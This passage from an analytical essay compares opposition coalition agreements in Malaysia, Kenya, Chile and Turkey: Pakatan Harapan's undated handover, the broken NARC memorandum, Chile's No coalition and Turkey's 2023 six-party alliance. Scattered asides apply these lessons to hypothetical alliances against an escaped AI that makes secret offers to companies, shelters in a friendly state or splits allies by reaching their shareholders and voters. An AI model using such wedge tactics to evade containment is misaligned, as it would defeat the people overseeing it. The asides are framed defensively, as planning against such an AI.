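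Ong also cites evidence that the National Front had won PAS over. UMNO leaders supported a PAS bill that would have opened the way to an Islamic criminal code, leaders of the two parties appeared together at public events, and PAS leaders openly said that UMNO had given them money for election expenses. The money was a direct payoff, but the bill was probably harder for the DAP to counter, because PAS could accept UMNO's help with it and still feel loyal to its principles.

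It is less clear that these favours caused the collapse. Ong does not date most of them, and the best-documented joint appearances took place at least two years after the coalition ended, before the 2018 election. This is better evidence that the government kept the DAP and PAS apart after they split than that it caused the split. According to Malay Mail (2019), Lim Kit Siang said the DAP's alliances with PAS had ended because PAS pushed for an Islamic state and supported Najib Razak, UMNO's leader and prime minister until 2018.

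### Leaving out the partner who cannot agree

The third coalition, Pakatan Harapan, did not include PAS, so the coalition's four members no longer had to agree with PAS about Islamic criminal law. They could leave PAS out because Amanah and Bersatu could seek Malay Muslim votes in its place.

But PAS was still on the ballot. Muslim voters who disliked something about Harapan could vote for PAS instead, and the National Front could try to use the party to split the opposition vote. According to field interviews by Elvin Ong and Jennifer Gandhi, another political scientist, the National Front gave PAS financial incentives to run in more than 150 of the 222 districts. The plan failed in 2018, when most voters who opposed the government chose Harapan.

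An electoral coalition can exclude a difficult partner and still win. Excluding a difficult state would be much less useful against an escaped AI that needs only one state to shelter it.

### What supporters did when they heard who would lead

With PAS outside, the most divisive question was who would govern. The DAP held more seats than any other opposition party, and many Malays feared a government under its control. The National Front ran several campaigns to encourage this fear.

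Gandhi and Ong (2019), in *Committed or Conditional Democrats?*, tested how much such a message could matter. They surveyed 2,195 opposition supporters by telephone from 14 August to 25 September 2017, before Harapan had said which party would lead. Of these, 1,277 backed a coalition party and 918 backed PAS. More than 90 percent of the coalition's supporters first said they would probably vote for it.

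The interviewers then divided people at random into three groups. One group heard only that Harapan might win if it stayed together. Another also heard that the DAP would be the largest party in the coalition and that its leader would become prime minister. The third heard the same about Bersatu. Everyone then said again how likely they were to vote for Harapan.

Gandhi and Ong expected Bersatu's supporters to react most strongly. On the privileges that Malaysian law gives to Malays, Bersatu stood between UMNO and the DAP but much closer to UMNO. A Bersatu supporter who cared about these privileges might therefore prefer UMNO in power to the DAP, even while wanting a change of government. DAP supporters had no such alternative, because UMNO was even further from their party's position than Bersatu was. The same reasoning applies to other coalitions.

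| Supporters of | Named as next to lead | People | Change in share likely to vote for Harapan | Share who gave a less favourable answer than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bersatu | Nobody | 114 | +11 points | 5% |
| Bersatu | The DAP | 76 | −32 points | 47% |
| DAP | Nobody | 136 | +6 points | 7% |
| DAP | Bersatu | 162 | 0 | 19% |

The message about the DAP reduced support for Harapan by about 30 percentage points more among Bersatu's supporters than among supporters of the other coalition parties. Gandhi and Ong found that hearing Bersatu would lead did not significantly change the share of DAP supporters likely to vote for the coalition. The last column suggests that some DAP supporters minded, but few minded enough to abandon the coalition.

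Amanah's supporters help to rule out another explanation, that people simply feared being dominated by a larger party. Amanah was also small and new, so that fear should have turned its supporters against the DAP as well. Instead, they became about 14 points more favourable to it, relative to the others. Gandhi and Ong attribute this to the DAP's long support for Amanah's leaders, which began when those leaders were still a faction within PAS. They accept that ethnic prejudice may explain part of the reaction among Bersatu's supporters.

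The survey has weaknesses. Fewer than 6 percent of those called took part, only 76 Bersatu supporters heard the message about the DAP, and stating an intention to an interviewer is not the same as voting. But even a much smaller reaction at the polls could have mattered. Harapan won 113 seats, one more than it needed for a majority. Gandhi and Ong estimate that it would have lost between 5 and 12 of the seats it took from the National Front if 30 percent of Bersatu's supporters had deserted.

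The message about the DAP was hypothetical but plausible, since about a third of respondents already expected the DAP to win the most seats in the coalition. A divider could therefore break up an alliance by telling its members' supporters something they have good reason to believe. The alliance could lose even if all its leaders kept their promises. An AI that could not tempt the heads of two companies to break a pact could tell one company's shareholders how much their rival stood to gain from it, or tell voters which foreign government would benefit.

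Gandhi and Ong advise opposition parties to announce before an election how they will share the offices, and to be generous to the party whose supporters have another party they could vote for. This generosity may be unfair to a larger and more loyal partner. The advice also qualifies the earlier suggestion that a pact should hide differences between its signatories. Publishing the agreement shows a divider which member's supporters need the most reassurance, but a secret agreement can't reassure them. In Malaysia the government already knew where Harapan was weak, so Harapan's leaders revealed little by publishing how they would share the offices.

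### The agreement of January 2018

The leaders of the four parties signed the agreement on 6 January 2018 and announced it the next day. Mahathir would become prime minister, and Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, the leader of PKR and Anwar's wife, would be his deputy. No Malaysian opposition coalition had previously announced before an election who would hold the top offices. The announcement was meant to reassure voters who feared a government led by the DAP, since Mahathir and Wan Azizah were both Malay Muslims.

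The choice was difficult for the DAP and PKR because Mahathir, as prime minister until 2003, had jailed some of the politicians who now accepted him as leader. Some PKR officials publicly objected, but one of the party's leaders told Ong that members had come to accept the choice because Anwar, who had himself been sacked and jailed under Mahathir, asked them to look at the bigger picture.

The agreement also divided the 165 seats in Peninsular Malaysia, with Bersatu to contest 52, PKR 51, the DAP 35 and Amanah 27 (Malaysiakini, *Bersatu to contest lion's share of peninsular parliamentary seats*, 2018). The research institute ISEAS (2018) praised the parties for settling this early, because it would prevent rival claims during the campaign, but noted that the agreement left out the seats in eastern Malaysia.

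Anwar was in prison for sodomy, after a trial that his supporters considered political, and could not stand for election. The parties agreed to seek a royal pardon for him if they won, after which Mahathir would hand him the premiership. They also agreed to limit prime ministers to two terms. The Star's *Pakatan names Dr Mahathir as prime minister-designate* (2018) and several other contemporary reports describe the pardon and the handover but give no date for the handover.

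Other accounts do give a deadline, but not the same one. A press report, *Pakatan's choice for PM 'comes with conditions'* (2018), reported an understanding that Mahathir had to step down within a year of winning. The Singapore research school RSIS (2018) wrote in May that he would make way within two years. Supporters of Mahathir and supporters of Anwar could therefore both claim to be keeping the agreement while expecting different things from it.

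The coalition added a long manifesto in March and decided by early April that all four parties would campaign under PKR's logo, so the DAP gave up a symbol it had used since 1967. Harapan won the election on 9 May, but one victory is not enough to tell how much the agreement contributed. Turkey's opposition lost in 2023 despite having a detailed joint programme.

### The handover without a date

The clause naming Mahathir as the first prime minister was soon tested when the king, before accepting him, offered the post to Wan Azizah. RSIS reported that she declined out of respect for the agreement, and Mahathir took office on 10 May. Because the agreement named one person for the job, she could not have accepted without plainly breaking it.

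The king pardoned Anwar within a week, which met the agreement's condition for the handover, but Mahathir stayed on as prime minister. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, described him as apparently stalling and suggested that he might be grooming Azmin Ali, a PKR minister close to him, as an alternative successor. This was an ordinary commitment problem, because Mahathir had needed Anwar's party to win the election but had much less to gain by keeping his promise once he was in office.

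Anwar's supporters wanted Mahathir to set a date for handing over power, while Mahathir's wanted him to stay, and the quarrel helped to bring down the government in February 2020. Bersatu left the coalition, Azmin and other members of parliament left PKR, and Mahathir resigned. Muhyiddin Yassin, who had signed the 2018 agreement as Bersatu's president, became prime minister with support from UMNO and from PAS, the party Harapan had excluded.

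The missing date was probably not the only cause. ISEAS (2024) traces the PKR defections to factions within a loosely organised party, which had already suffered large defections in 2009 and 2014. It also describes a wider loss of trust in the coalition's leadership. Some politicians might have left whatever the agreement said about the handover.

A fixed date for Mahathir to leave would mainly have helped by ending the argument about whether he was late, so that the other parties could have held him to the promise together. It would not have removed his reasons to stay, and it might even have given Anwar's opponents a deadline to act. To give Mahathir a reason to leave on time, the other parties would also have needed a penalty, such as an agreement that their ministers would resign if he stayed past the date. No wording can guarantee the result, since politicians have broken promises to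 share power, as in Kenya after 2002, and kept them, as in Chile after 1988.

The leaders may have left the date out because they could not agree on one, or because they did not know when the king would act. They could easily have solved the second problem by counting from the event, for example by requiring a handover within six months of the pardon. A pact among AI companies could set its deadline the same way, by requiring each company to report an AI's secret offer within 48 hours of receiving it. If the pact only required companies to report "promptly", a company tempted by the offer could spend weeks considering it and still claim to be complying. With a fixed deadline, the other signatories can at least tell whether a company they catch negotiating has broken its word.

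## Kenya's broken agreement of 2002 and Chile's kept agreement of 1988

After Malaysia's opposition won, its leaders could argue about what their promise meant because it had no date. Kenya's opposition leaders had less room to argue in 2002 because they had agreed who would get which office, but their new president ignored the agreement within days of taking power. In Chile, the parties that defeated General Augusto Pinochet in a 1988 plebiscite stayed together and governed from 1990 to 2010.

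The Kenya African National Union (KANU) had ruled Kenya since independence in 1963. Its opponents failed to unite for the elections of 1992 and 1997. *Beyond Election Campaign Rhetoric* (Wanyande and Asingo, 2004) blames ethnic polarisation and the leaders' greed for power. In 1997 the opposition candidates Mwai Kibaki, Raila Odinga and Kijana Wamalwa each came first in their home province, but President Daniel arap Moi won the election.

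Moi then tried to win Odinga over. He made him a minister in 2001, and in March 2002 Odinga's party merged with KANU. Odinga insisted that Moi had promised to support him as the next president. Moi denied it, and in July he backed Uhuru Kenyatta instead. *Mergers and Disintegrations* (Kalimi, Wekesa and Mwangi, 2024) treats this as the breach of an agreement. Odinga and other KANU leaders disappointed by Moi's choice left the party in October, which gave the opposition the partner it had lacked.

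Suspicion still kept some people out of the new alliance. James Orengo, a rival presidential candidate, said the alliance had refused to let him in, while his critics claimed KANU had bought him. In a chapter of *Politics of Transition* (Oyugi, Wanyande and Odhiambo-Mbai, 2003), Peter Wanyande argues that the bribery charge was campaign propaganda and that a rival faction of Orengo's own party had probably blocked him. If Wanyande is right, allies can spread false suspicion about each other without a divider's help.

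### The public memorandum and the private one

Odinga's group, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), formed the National Rainbow Coalition (NARC) with the National Alliance Party of Kenya (NAK), a collection of about thirteen parties that had already chosen Kibaki as its candidate. They based the coalition on two memoranda. The first set out policies and principles for the new government, and the leaders presented it publicly at the Hilton in Nairobi. The second divided up the government. Eight leaders, known as the Summit, signed it at the Nairobi Club and left it with a lawyer, Ambrose Rachier.

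The activist Oduor Ong'wen describes both documents in a 2022 memoir, which the Kenyan newspaper The Standard excerpted. The journalist Martin Mutua adds that the Summit signed the private text on 21 October 2002, a day before the public one, without telling the people who had negotiated the public one. Some of his sources were anonymous.

The private memorandum gave each wing half of the cabinet and was to remain in force until the 2007 election. According to The Standard's *Nasa leaders after unveiling their flag bearer*, the heads of the Catholic and Anglican churches and of the Supreme Council of Muslims were to settle any dispute about its meaning. It also assigned senior offices to each wing, and the leaders then agreed informally on names. Mutua lists them:

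| Office | Intended holder | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | Kijana Wamalwa | NAK |
| Second vice-president | Kalonzo Musyoka | LDP |
| Prime minister | Raila Odinga | LDP |
| First deputy prime minister | George Saitoti | LDP |
| Second deputy prime minister | Charity Ngilu | NAK |
| Third deputy prime minister | Kipruto Kirwa | NAK |
| Senior coordinating minister | Moody Awori | LDP |

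Kibaki won the presidency on 27 December with about 62 percent of the vote. He filled only one of the offices in the table, Wamalwa's. The others did not exist under the constitution, and he did not create them.

By Ong'wen's count, Kibaki's first cabinet had 15 ministers from his own wing and 8 from the LDP, most of whom the LDP had not nominated. Awori, an LDP leader who later became Kibaki's vice-president, gives a slightly different account in his memoir, which The Star's *How Mt Kenya 'Mafia' made Kibaki betray Raila* (2022) summarises. He says each wing was to put forward 12 names, and Kibaki dropped four from a list that was apparently the LDP's. That would also leave eight LDP ministers, but the LDP would have nominated all of them.

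Awori tried to arrange a meeting of the Summit after the election. Kibaki's aide Matere Keriri told him that nobody needed the Summit any more, because the president had already formed his cabinet. When Awori asked about the memorandum, Keriri laughed and replied, "What about it?"

Ong'wen was close to Odinga and later became executive director of his party, so he is not a neutral witness. But Ngilu, who had signed for Kibaki's side, also told Mutua that the memorandum existed and that Kibaki had reneged on it, though she too had lost a promised office.

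Kibaki's allies did not deny the promise, but defended him by arguing that a prime minister would create a second centre of power and make the government unstable. Kwama reports in *Disputed MoU that denied Raila Odinga premiership in 2003* that Kirwa called the memorandum irrelevant, and that the politician Peter Ndwiga wanted Kenyans to decide on the post at the conference then drafting a new constitution. Ndwiga had a point, because eight politicians could not change the constitution by private agreement, and NARC's 125 of the 210 elected seats in parliament fell short of the two thirds needed to amend it.

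But this doesn't explain the cabinet, which Kibaki could have divided equally on his own authority. Ong'wen also cites a September 2003 newspaper report that John Michuki, one of Kibaki's ministers, told a rally his side had proposed the post of prime minister so that one of their own could share power with Moi. With Moi gone, Michuki saw no need for the post.

Kibaki may not have made all these decisions himself. He was still recovering from a road accident, and Nation's *Kenyans' hope for change faded after things began to fall apart* reports that insiders apparently took advantage of his poor health to make appointments that favoured people from his home region. The Summit had bargained with Kibaki, but some of the people who controlled access to him after the election had never attended its meetings.

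### Why Kibaki no longer had to pay

Before the election, Kibaki and Odinga needed each other. Kibaki had lost in 1992 and 1997, and Odinga could bring him voters he had failed to win alone. Kibaki gave up nothing at that point by promising Odinga the premiership, because he would have to deliver it only if he won.

The LDP had to keep its side of the agreement first. Its leaders gave up their own hopes of the presidency, endorsed Kibaki and campaigned for him, including while he was in England for treatment. After the election, they could not undo any of this. Kibaki now had the power to appoint ministers and a term that ran until 2007.

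The LDP could still threaten to leave the government, but its ministers would then have lost their jobs, and Kibaki could find replacements. Within two years he had brought in politicians from KANU, the party NARC had defeated, and from Ford-People, another opposition party. The religious leaders could have ruled against him, but they could not have made him comply.

The LDP's leaders could probably see much of this in advance, and Odinga had just had a similar experience with Moi. They may have signed anyway because even eight ministries were better than anything KANU would offer them. This weakened their bargaining position, since Kibaki had little to fear from partners who would be better off with him even if he cheated them.

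Breaking the promise eventually hurt Kibaki too. By Ong'wen's figures, it gave his wing only three or four more ministries than an equal split would have. It also let him avoid having a powerful prime minister, but he lost the partner that had helped him win. A more patient president might have kept the agreement for that reason alone, much as a patient subordinate in Cason and Mui's repeated game turns down the bribe.

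Allies can reduce this problem by securing what they were promised before the winner stops needing them. Suppose several AI companies cooperate to contain an escaped AI, and the only surviving copy ends up on one company's servers. If that company has only promised to share what it learns, it may keep the valuable system to itself. The other companies would be safer if their engineers already worked in the facility and the system could not run without keys they held.

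### What secrecy did to the agreement

Keeping the text private had a practical advantage before the election. If the leaders had announced who would get each office, politicians who were left out might have rebelled during the campaign, and KANU could have told each ethnic group that its leader had received too little. The laboratory leaders who read their subordinates' messages similarly used them to choose whom to take from.

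Secrecy helped Kibaki after the election, because his voters knew about the policies but had never heard that they were also choosing Odinga as prime minister. The writer Mukoma wa Ngugi argued that a memorandum signed behind closed doors should not bind the Kenyan people. LDP members of parliament had to persuade the public that a promise existed before they could complain that Kibaki had broken it. Twenty-five of them issued a statement demanding that he honour the promise, but he did not create the post. An earlier announcement would have made the breach more embarrassing, but Kibaki would still have controlled the appointments.

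### The referendum, the crisis and a second bargain

The quarrel over the premiership moved to the conference on the new constitution. Odinga's side wanted a powerful prime minister, but the government's draft gave the office less power. When Kibaki put that draft to a referendum in November 2005, Odinga and his allies campaigned against it, and about 58 percent of voters rejected it. Kibaki then dismissed his whole cabinet and formed a new one without the ministers who had opposed him.

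The campaign against the draft gave rise to the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM), and Odinga stood as its candidate against Kibaki in December 2007. The electoral commission declared Kibaki the winner after a count that Odinga's supporters said was rigged. More than 1,000 people died in the violence that followed, and about 600,000 fled their homes. The broken memorandum was only one cause of the violence. It had helped turn the leaders of the coalition that won in 2002 into opponents, but the disputed count, old conflicts over land and the belief that Kibaki's government favoured his own ethnic group, the Kikuyu, also contributed.

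Kibaki and Odinga settled the crisis in February 2008, after mediation led by Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general. They agreed to share the cabinet and make Odinga prime minister. Ngilu later said this was the same arrangement the Summit had agreed in 2002.

In 2008 the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) warned that this second agreement was fragile too. If Kibaki's party walked out, he would remain president, but Odinga's party would lose the premiership and its ministries. The agreement also left the penalties for leaving unclear. Yet the coalition lasted until the 2013 election.

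The comparison is useful because Kibaki and Odinga made a similar bargain twice. The second time, parliament wrote the office of prime minister into the constitution before Odinga took it up, so Kibaki could no longer avoid creating it. Odinga's party, ODM, had won 99 seats to 43 for Kibaki's, and everyone had just seen what a breakdown could lead to. Odinga had none of these advantages in 2002, and it's hard to say which mattered most.

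### Whether registering pacts changed anything

Kenya's *Political Parties Act* (2011) now requires parties to register their coalition agreements. They must deposit an agreement made before an election with the Registrar of Political Parties at least three months before the vote. If the coalition registers as a party in its own right, the deadline is 120 days before a general election. An agreement made after an election is due within 21 days of signing.

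The agreement must include a procedure for settling disputes, penalties for breach and a route of appeal to a tribunal. It must also give a formula for sharing positions "in the coalition structure". This wording does not clearly cover cabinet seats, which were the main issue in 2002. Depositing an agreement does not necessarily make it public either. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Political Parties (Amendment) Bill, 2022* (October 2022) would have required the registrar to send out certified copies, but the Act contains no such duty.

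The two main coalitions in the 2013 election followed the procedure and deposited their agreements, according to The Standard's *Coalition pacts must adhere to rules on formation of alliances*, and could add to them later. Registration can make it harder for a party to leave a coalition. In April 2022 the registrar refused a party's request to withdraw, saying she had no power to release it once the coalition had registered as a party, according to a judgment published by Kenya Law (2022).

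Kenya Kwanza, the coalition that supported William Ruto for president in 2022, wrote a much more detailed agreement than NARC's. Kenya Law's *Njiru & 11 others v Kenya Kwanza Coalition & 18 others* (2025) sets out its terms as the petitioners described them. Two smaller parties would share 30 percent of a range of senior government posts, and Moses Wetang'ula, who led one of them, would be the coalition's nominee for Speaker of the National Assembly. Ruto won, and Wetang'ula became Speaker. That may show the value of a detailed, registered text, but Ruto also needed his partners' votes, because the rival Azimio coalition had won 171 Assembly seats to Kenya Kwanza's 165.

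The law was less effective at holding Azimio together. After the election, 14 of its members moved to Kenya Kwanza. In October 2022 Wetang'ula accepted the move and declared his own coalition the majority, by 179 to 157. The High Court overturned that decision in February 2025, noting that nobody had produced a coalition agreement between the 14 and Kenya Kwanza, according to The Standard's *Case declines to kick out Wetang'ula as speaker*.

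By then Kenya Kwanza had controlled the house for 28 months. Within days of the judgment, Wetang'ula ruled that the coalition still had the majority, this time by 165 to 154, as Nairobi Law Monthly's *Speaker Moses Wetangula set to make ruling on House majority status* reports. The Court of Appeal later refused to suspend the judgment while appeals were pending.

Kenyan leaders also kept making important deals outside the registration system. In 2018 President Kenyatta made peace with Odinga in a deal known as the handshake, and in 2024 Ruto brought Odinga's allies into his government. In Mwananchi's *Ruto, Raila and the lure of unwritten political deals*, one scholar says politicians find written agreements too rigid when circumstances change quickly. Ruto and Odinga did sign a memorandum in March 2025, months after they began sharing power. *Ruto-ODM pact turns 2027 poll coalition deal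 amid questions* (Murunga, 2026) reports that by August 2026 their parties were turning the arrangement into an alliance for the 2027 election.

So the Act seems to have improved how parties document their agreements more than how well they keep them. Registration can prove what the parties promised, which would have spared the LDP one argument in 2003, but it does little to stop a partner who can gain control first and defend a lawsuit later. AI companies that deposited a pact with a regulator would have the same problem. If one of them accepted an AI's offer, a judgment two years later would probably come too late.

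### The coalition for the "No" in Chile

Pinochet had ruled Chile since the military coup of 1973. His 1980 constitution provided for a plebiscite in which Chileans would vote Yes or No on a single candidate, chosen by the military commanders, for an eight-year term as president. In 1988 the commanders chose Pinochet. If he lost, he would stay in office for a little over a year, during which the country would hold an open election.

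On 2 February 1988, more than a dozen opposition parties agreed to campaign together for a No vote. The largest was the Christian Democratic Party, and its partners included several Socialist groups. The Christian Democrats and Socialists had good reasons to distrust each other. The Christian Democrats had opposed the government of the Socialist president Salvador Allende, and many of their leaders had at first accepted the coup that overthrew it.

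The parties agreed to seek a No vote, to watch the polling stations and, if they won, to work for a return to full democracy. The ballot had no opposition candidate, which helped them greatly because they could put off agreeing on a president, their most divisive question, until they had beaten Pinochet once and learned to work together.

The coalition left out the Communist Party, which had endorsed armed resistance and had links to a guerrilla group that nearly killed Pinochet in 1986. The Christian Democrats would not join a formal alliance with the party, and its presence would have helped the government frighten moderate voters. The Communists first opposed taking part in the plebiscite but eventually told their supporters to vote No. Those votes counted just as much from outside the coalition, and because the plebiscite had only two options, the Communists could not split the opposition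 by running their own candidate.

The government's campaign also warned that a No victory would bring back the shortages and inflation of Allende's last years. Chile's economy was growing quickly in 1988, so voters had something to lose. The coalition's economists answered by promising to respect private property, control inflation and keep the economy open to trade, while spending more on the poor. Each side had 15 minutes of television a night for almost a month, and the coalition used much of its time for cheerful broadcasts with the slogan "joy is coming".

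The No side won on 5 October by about 56 percent to 44. The broadcasts may have helped, but so did a large drive to register voters, and many Chileans had made up their minds about Pinochet long before. The promise of stability was probably credible because the parties had moved towards it. They also kept that promise in office, raising taxes to pay for social spending but leaving most of the market economy in place.

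### Why the Chilean alliance lasted

Victory in Kenya immediately gave one ally the presidency, whereas the Chilean allies still had to win an election in December 1989, and none could safely abandon the others before then. After a hard contest over the nomination, the parties agreed on Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat. He won with about 55 percent of the vote and brought Socialists and other partners into his cabinet. The coalition also won the next three presidential elections.

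Chile's agreement held partly because the coalition's members shared the gains. A Chilean president could not serve two terms in a row, so the coalition had to choose a new candidate each time, and a leader who lost one nomination could hope for the next. Ricardo Lagos lost the coalition's primary to a Christian Democrat in 1993, stayed, won the primary in 1999 and became president. In Kenya, Kibaki could stand again in 2007, and Odinga had no similar turn to wait for. The Chilean parties also tended to give a minister a deputy from a different party, which let them monitor each other.

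But the allies in Kenya could also have expected to gain from winning together again, so that prospect can't be the whole explanation. The Christian Democrats had fewer good alternatives than Kibaki did. Their other possible partners were the parties of the right, which had mostly supported Pinochet, and many Christian Democratic voters would have seen such an alliance as a betrayal.

Chile's electoral rules made leaving even less attractive. Each congressional district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it received at least twice as many votes as the next list. If the coalition had 60 percent of the vote in a district and the right had 40, each would win one seat. If a party with 28 percent then left the coalition, the right would win one seat with 40 percent, the rest of the coalition would win the other with 32, and the party that left would win nothing.

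The rule also created a danger for the coalition, because in each district it had to run two candidates who might not both win. The political scientists John Carey and Peter Siavelis found that the coalition often gave government jobs to strong candidates who had lost in risky districts. The jobs compensated them for taking a loss for the alliance, and the coalition could offer such jobs as long as it held the presidency.

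Pinochet's government introduced the two-seat rule after losing the plebiscite, so the rule cannot explain why the parties came together in 1988. It probably helped keep them together afterwards. Chile replaced the rule in 2015, and at the next election, in 2017, the Christian Democrats ran their own presidential candidate and a separate list for Congress. Their split is broadly consistent with the rule having held the alliance together, but it may also reflect some Christian Democrats' unhappiness that the Communists had joined in 2013.

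Kenya's rules encouraged alliances before an election but did little to preserve them afterwards. To win, a presidential candidate needed at least a quarter of the vote in five of the eight provinces, which gave candidates a reason to seek partners from other regions. Once elected, a president would not face this requirement again for five years.

The Chilean military also gave the allies a reason to stay together. Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, and the president had no power to dismiss him. The army made shows of force in 1990 and 1993, and unelected senators helped the right block reforms. An open split in the coalition would have been dangerous. In Kenya, by contrast, Moi retired peacefully, and Kibaki soon treated members of KANU as possible partners.

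But the military threat can't explain why the coalition stayed together in later years. British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, and in 2005 Chile abolished the appointed seats and let the president dismiss military commanders. The coalition still won the next election. The threat probably mattered most at the beginning, and later the electoral rules and the chance to share power gave the parties enough reason to stay.

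An alliance against an AI might lose its common threat much faster than the Chilean parties did. If governments shut down a dangerous system, any of them might conclude that the emergency was over and try to build a similar system. The alliance would need to offer its members something they still wanted after the shutdown, such as access to shared computing power that a government would lose by leaving.

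## Turkey in 2023: a detailed joint programme and a lost election

The Chilean parties could put off choosing a presidential candidate because the 1988 ballot named only Pinochet. Turkey's opposition also delayed its choice before the May 2023 election, even though its supporters would need a candidate to vote for. Six opposition parties spent more than a year planning how they would govern, agreed on a candidate ten weeks before the vote, and lost to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

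Erdoğan had led Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister and from 2014 as president. In a 2017 referendum, voters approved an executive presidency with few checks on it. In August 2022, the German research institute SWP considered Turkish elections neither free nor fair because the government had so much control over the bureaucracy, the courts and the media. But Erdoğan had won the presidency only narrowly, with 51.8 percent of the vote in 2014 and 52.6 percent in 2018. By the summer of 2022, inflation was close to 80 percent and his approval rating had fallen to 41.5 percent.

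The opposition also had a recent success to copy. In the 2019 local elections its two largest parties backed joint candidates in many cities and won Istanbul and Ankara. The pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) supported those candidates in the biggest cities without joining the alliance, and SWP considers its support a major reason for the victories.

### What the six parties agreed

The largest of the six was the Republican People's Party (CHP), a secular centre-left party led by Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. The second largest was the nationalist Good Party, led by Meral Akşener. The others were the Islamist Felicity Party, the centre-right Democrat Party, and two small parties whose leaders, Ali Babacan and Ahmet Davutoğlu, had served in Erdoğan's governments.

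On 28 February 2022 the six leaders signed a 48-page declaration promising to end the executive presidency, according to The National's *Turkish opposition vows return to parliamentary democracy* (2022). In November they published the constitutional amendments this would require. A prime minister would run the government, the president would become a non-partisan head of state, and parliament would regain control of the budget. The interior ministry would lose its power to dismiss elected mayors and appoint replacements, which it had used mostly against those from the HDP.

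The full programme followed on 30 January 2023. Bianet's *Türkiye's main opposition bloc unveils government program* gives its length as 244 pages, and Alan's *Turkish opposition bloc announces election manifesto* puts the number of pledges at more than 2,300. Nine working groups, each with members from all six parties, drafted it. Kılıçdaroğlu boasted that the leaders had taken every decision in it unanimously, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Six-party government program is the first of its kind, CHP leader says*.

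The six parties reached unanimity partly by avoiding issues that divided them. The foreign policy chapter mentions few specific disputes other than those over Cyprus, Greece and the Eastern Mediterranean. According to SWP's *The Post-Erdoğan Vision of Turkish Opposition* (2023), the parties deliberately gave foreign policy little space in their joint agenda, partly because they disagreed about it.

 

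The economic chapter was more detailed, but it did not settle who would run the economy. Babacan's party and Akşener's each wanted its own people in charge.

The six also had to change the constitution to keep their central promise. That required three fifths or two thirds of parliament, depending on the procedure, and polls suggested they would fall short. Kenya's leaders had made a similar promise in 2002, when they shared out offices that only a constitutional amendment could create.

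### What they left open

About four months before the vote, the six parties had still not chosen a presidential candidate. CHP's *Joint Statement January 5, 2023* (2023) lists five texts their leaders had already agreed on and announces two more. The leaders decided only at that point to open negotiations on the candidate.

The opposition parties had reasons to wait before naming a joint candidate. An early announcement would have given pro-government media more time to attack the candidate, and each party kept some bargaining power until the choice was made. The parties also faced a commitment problem. The new president would inherit all of Erdoğan's powers and was supposed to give most of them up, but a popular candidate who won easily might decide to keep them.

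The two most popular candidates were Ekrem İmamoğlu and Mansur Yavaş, the CHP mayors of Istanbul and Ankara. Kılıçdaroğlu trailed both in the polls and had led his party to a series of defeats. SWP points out that his weakness made him more acceptable to the other leaders, since he would need their support to govern and had repeatedly promised to hand power back to parliament. His weakness made that promise believable, but it also made him less likely to win.

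In December 2022 a court complicated the choice of candidate by sentencing İmamoğlu to prison and banning him from politics. He could appeal, but the alliance risked losing its candidate if it nominated him and the appeal failed during the campaign.

The alliance's structure also slowed it down. İşçi Kuru, in *Pre-Electoral Coalitions in the Shadow of Hyperpresidentialism and Polarization*, traces the opposition's alliances through the presidential elections of 2014, 2018 and 2023. She argues that the six leaders negotiated as equals even though their parties differed greatly in size, which led to deadlock over the candidate, the joint lists for parliament and the campaign message. Equality probably reassured the small parties, but it left the six leaders with no accepted way to settle disagreements. An alliance of AI companies could have the same problem if every member had to approve each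 response to an AI that acts within hours.

The other open question was how to deal with the HDP. The government accused it of links to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that has fought the Turkish state since 1984 and that the European Union lists as a terrorist organisation. Prosecutors were asking the Constitutional Court to ban the HDP. The opposition needed HDP voters to win the presidency, but the Good Party refused any contact with the HDP. The HDP refused to support Yavaş or Akşener, and wanted any talks held in public, where Good Party voters would see them.

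### Akşener leaves for three days

Five of the leaders settled on Kılıçdaroğlu at a meeting on 2 March 2023. Akşener walked out of the alliance the next day and accused the others of imposing their choice. She called on the mayors İmamoğlu and Yavaş to run instead, but neither did.

Akşener returned to the alliance on 6 March after a compromise. Kılıçdaroğlu would be the candidate and, if he won, would appoint the other five leaders and both mayors as vice presidents, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Turkey's Visionary Opposition*. Akşener had not secured either mayor as the candidate, but she could tell her voters that both of these popular politicians would be part of the government.

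The government did not have to cause this split, because the leaders had already disagreed about the candidate for months. The programme did not name a candidate, so it could not settle that disagreement. Its 2,300 pledges may have given Akşener a reason to return, since leaving meant abandoning a year's work, but the offer made before she returned was about political offices. All six parties then stayed in the alliance until the election.

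### A wedge aimed at voters

A divider can try to split an alliance's leaders so that a party withdraws, or try to draw away their voters while the leaders stay together. A signed agreement mainly influences the leaders, who expect to share the rewards and have made each other promises that don't bind their voters.

Turkish party leaders had a good deal of control over their own organisations and, according to SWP, had expelled internal opponents to limit challenges. Tuncel Gurlek (2024), in *Pre-Electoral Opposition Coalitions in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes*, finds that opposition parties with very different ideologies can reach agreement only if each has a strong internal structure. A leader who can discipline party officials is a more reliable partner, but cannot control how the party's supporters vote. Gandhi and Ong's survey in Malaysia had already suggested how conditional those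 supporters' backing for a coalition can be.

The government used the Kurdish question to reach nationalist voters. The day after the programme appeared, Erdoğan's ally Devlet Bahçeli called it a "treason document" and an assurance to separatism (Hürriyet Daily News, *Nation Alliance's government program a 'treason document,' says MHP leader*). The HDP then decided not to run a presidential candidate and in late April openly endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu. He needed this support, but it made the government's charge more plausible to nationalists.

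At a rally in Istanbul on 7 May, Erdoğan showed the crowd a doctored video. Somebody had joined Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign film to unrelated footage of Murat Karayılan, a PKK commander, so that Karayılan seemed to clap along to the campaign song. Fact-checkers soon identified the splice. In a television interview before the runoff, Erdoğan more or less conceded that the video might be a montage but maintained that the PKK supported his opponent.

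It is hard to tell how many votes the video changed, because it repeated a charge that the government had been making for months. Preparing voters for misleading videos might have helped them reject the fabricated part, which was the PKK commander's appearance in the campaign. But a nationalist who knew the video was false could still object to the HDP's endorsement, which was real. The joint programme did little to address that objection, since the HDP had not signed it and the six parties had no common position on working with the HDP.

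### The results

| Candidate | First round, 14 May | Runoff, 28 May |
|---|---|---|
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu | 44.9% | 47.8% |
| Sinan Oğan | 5.2% | – |
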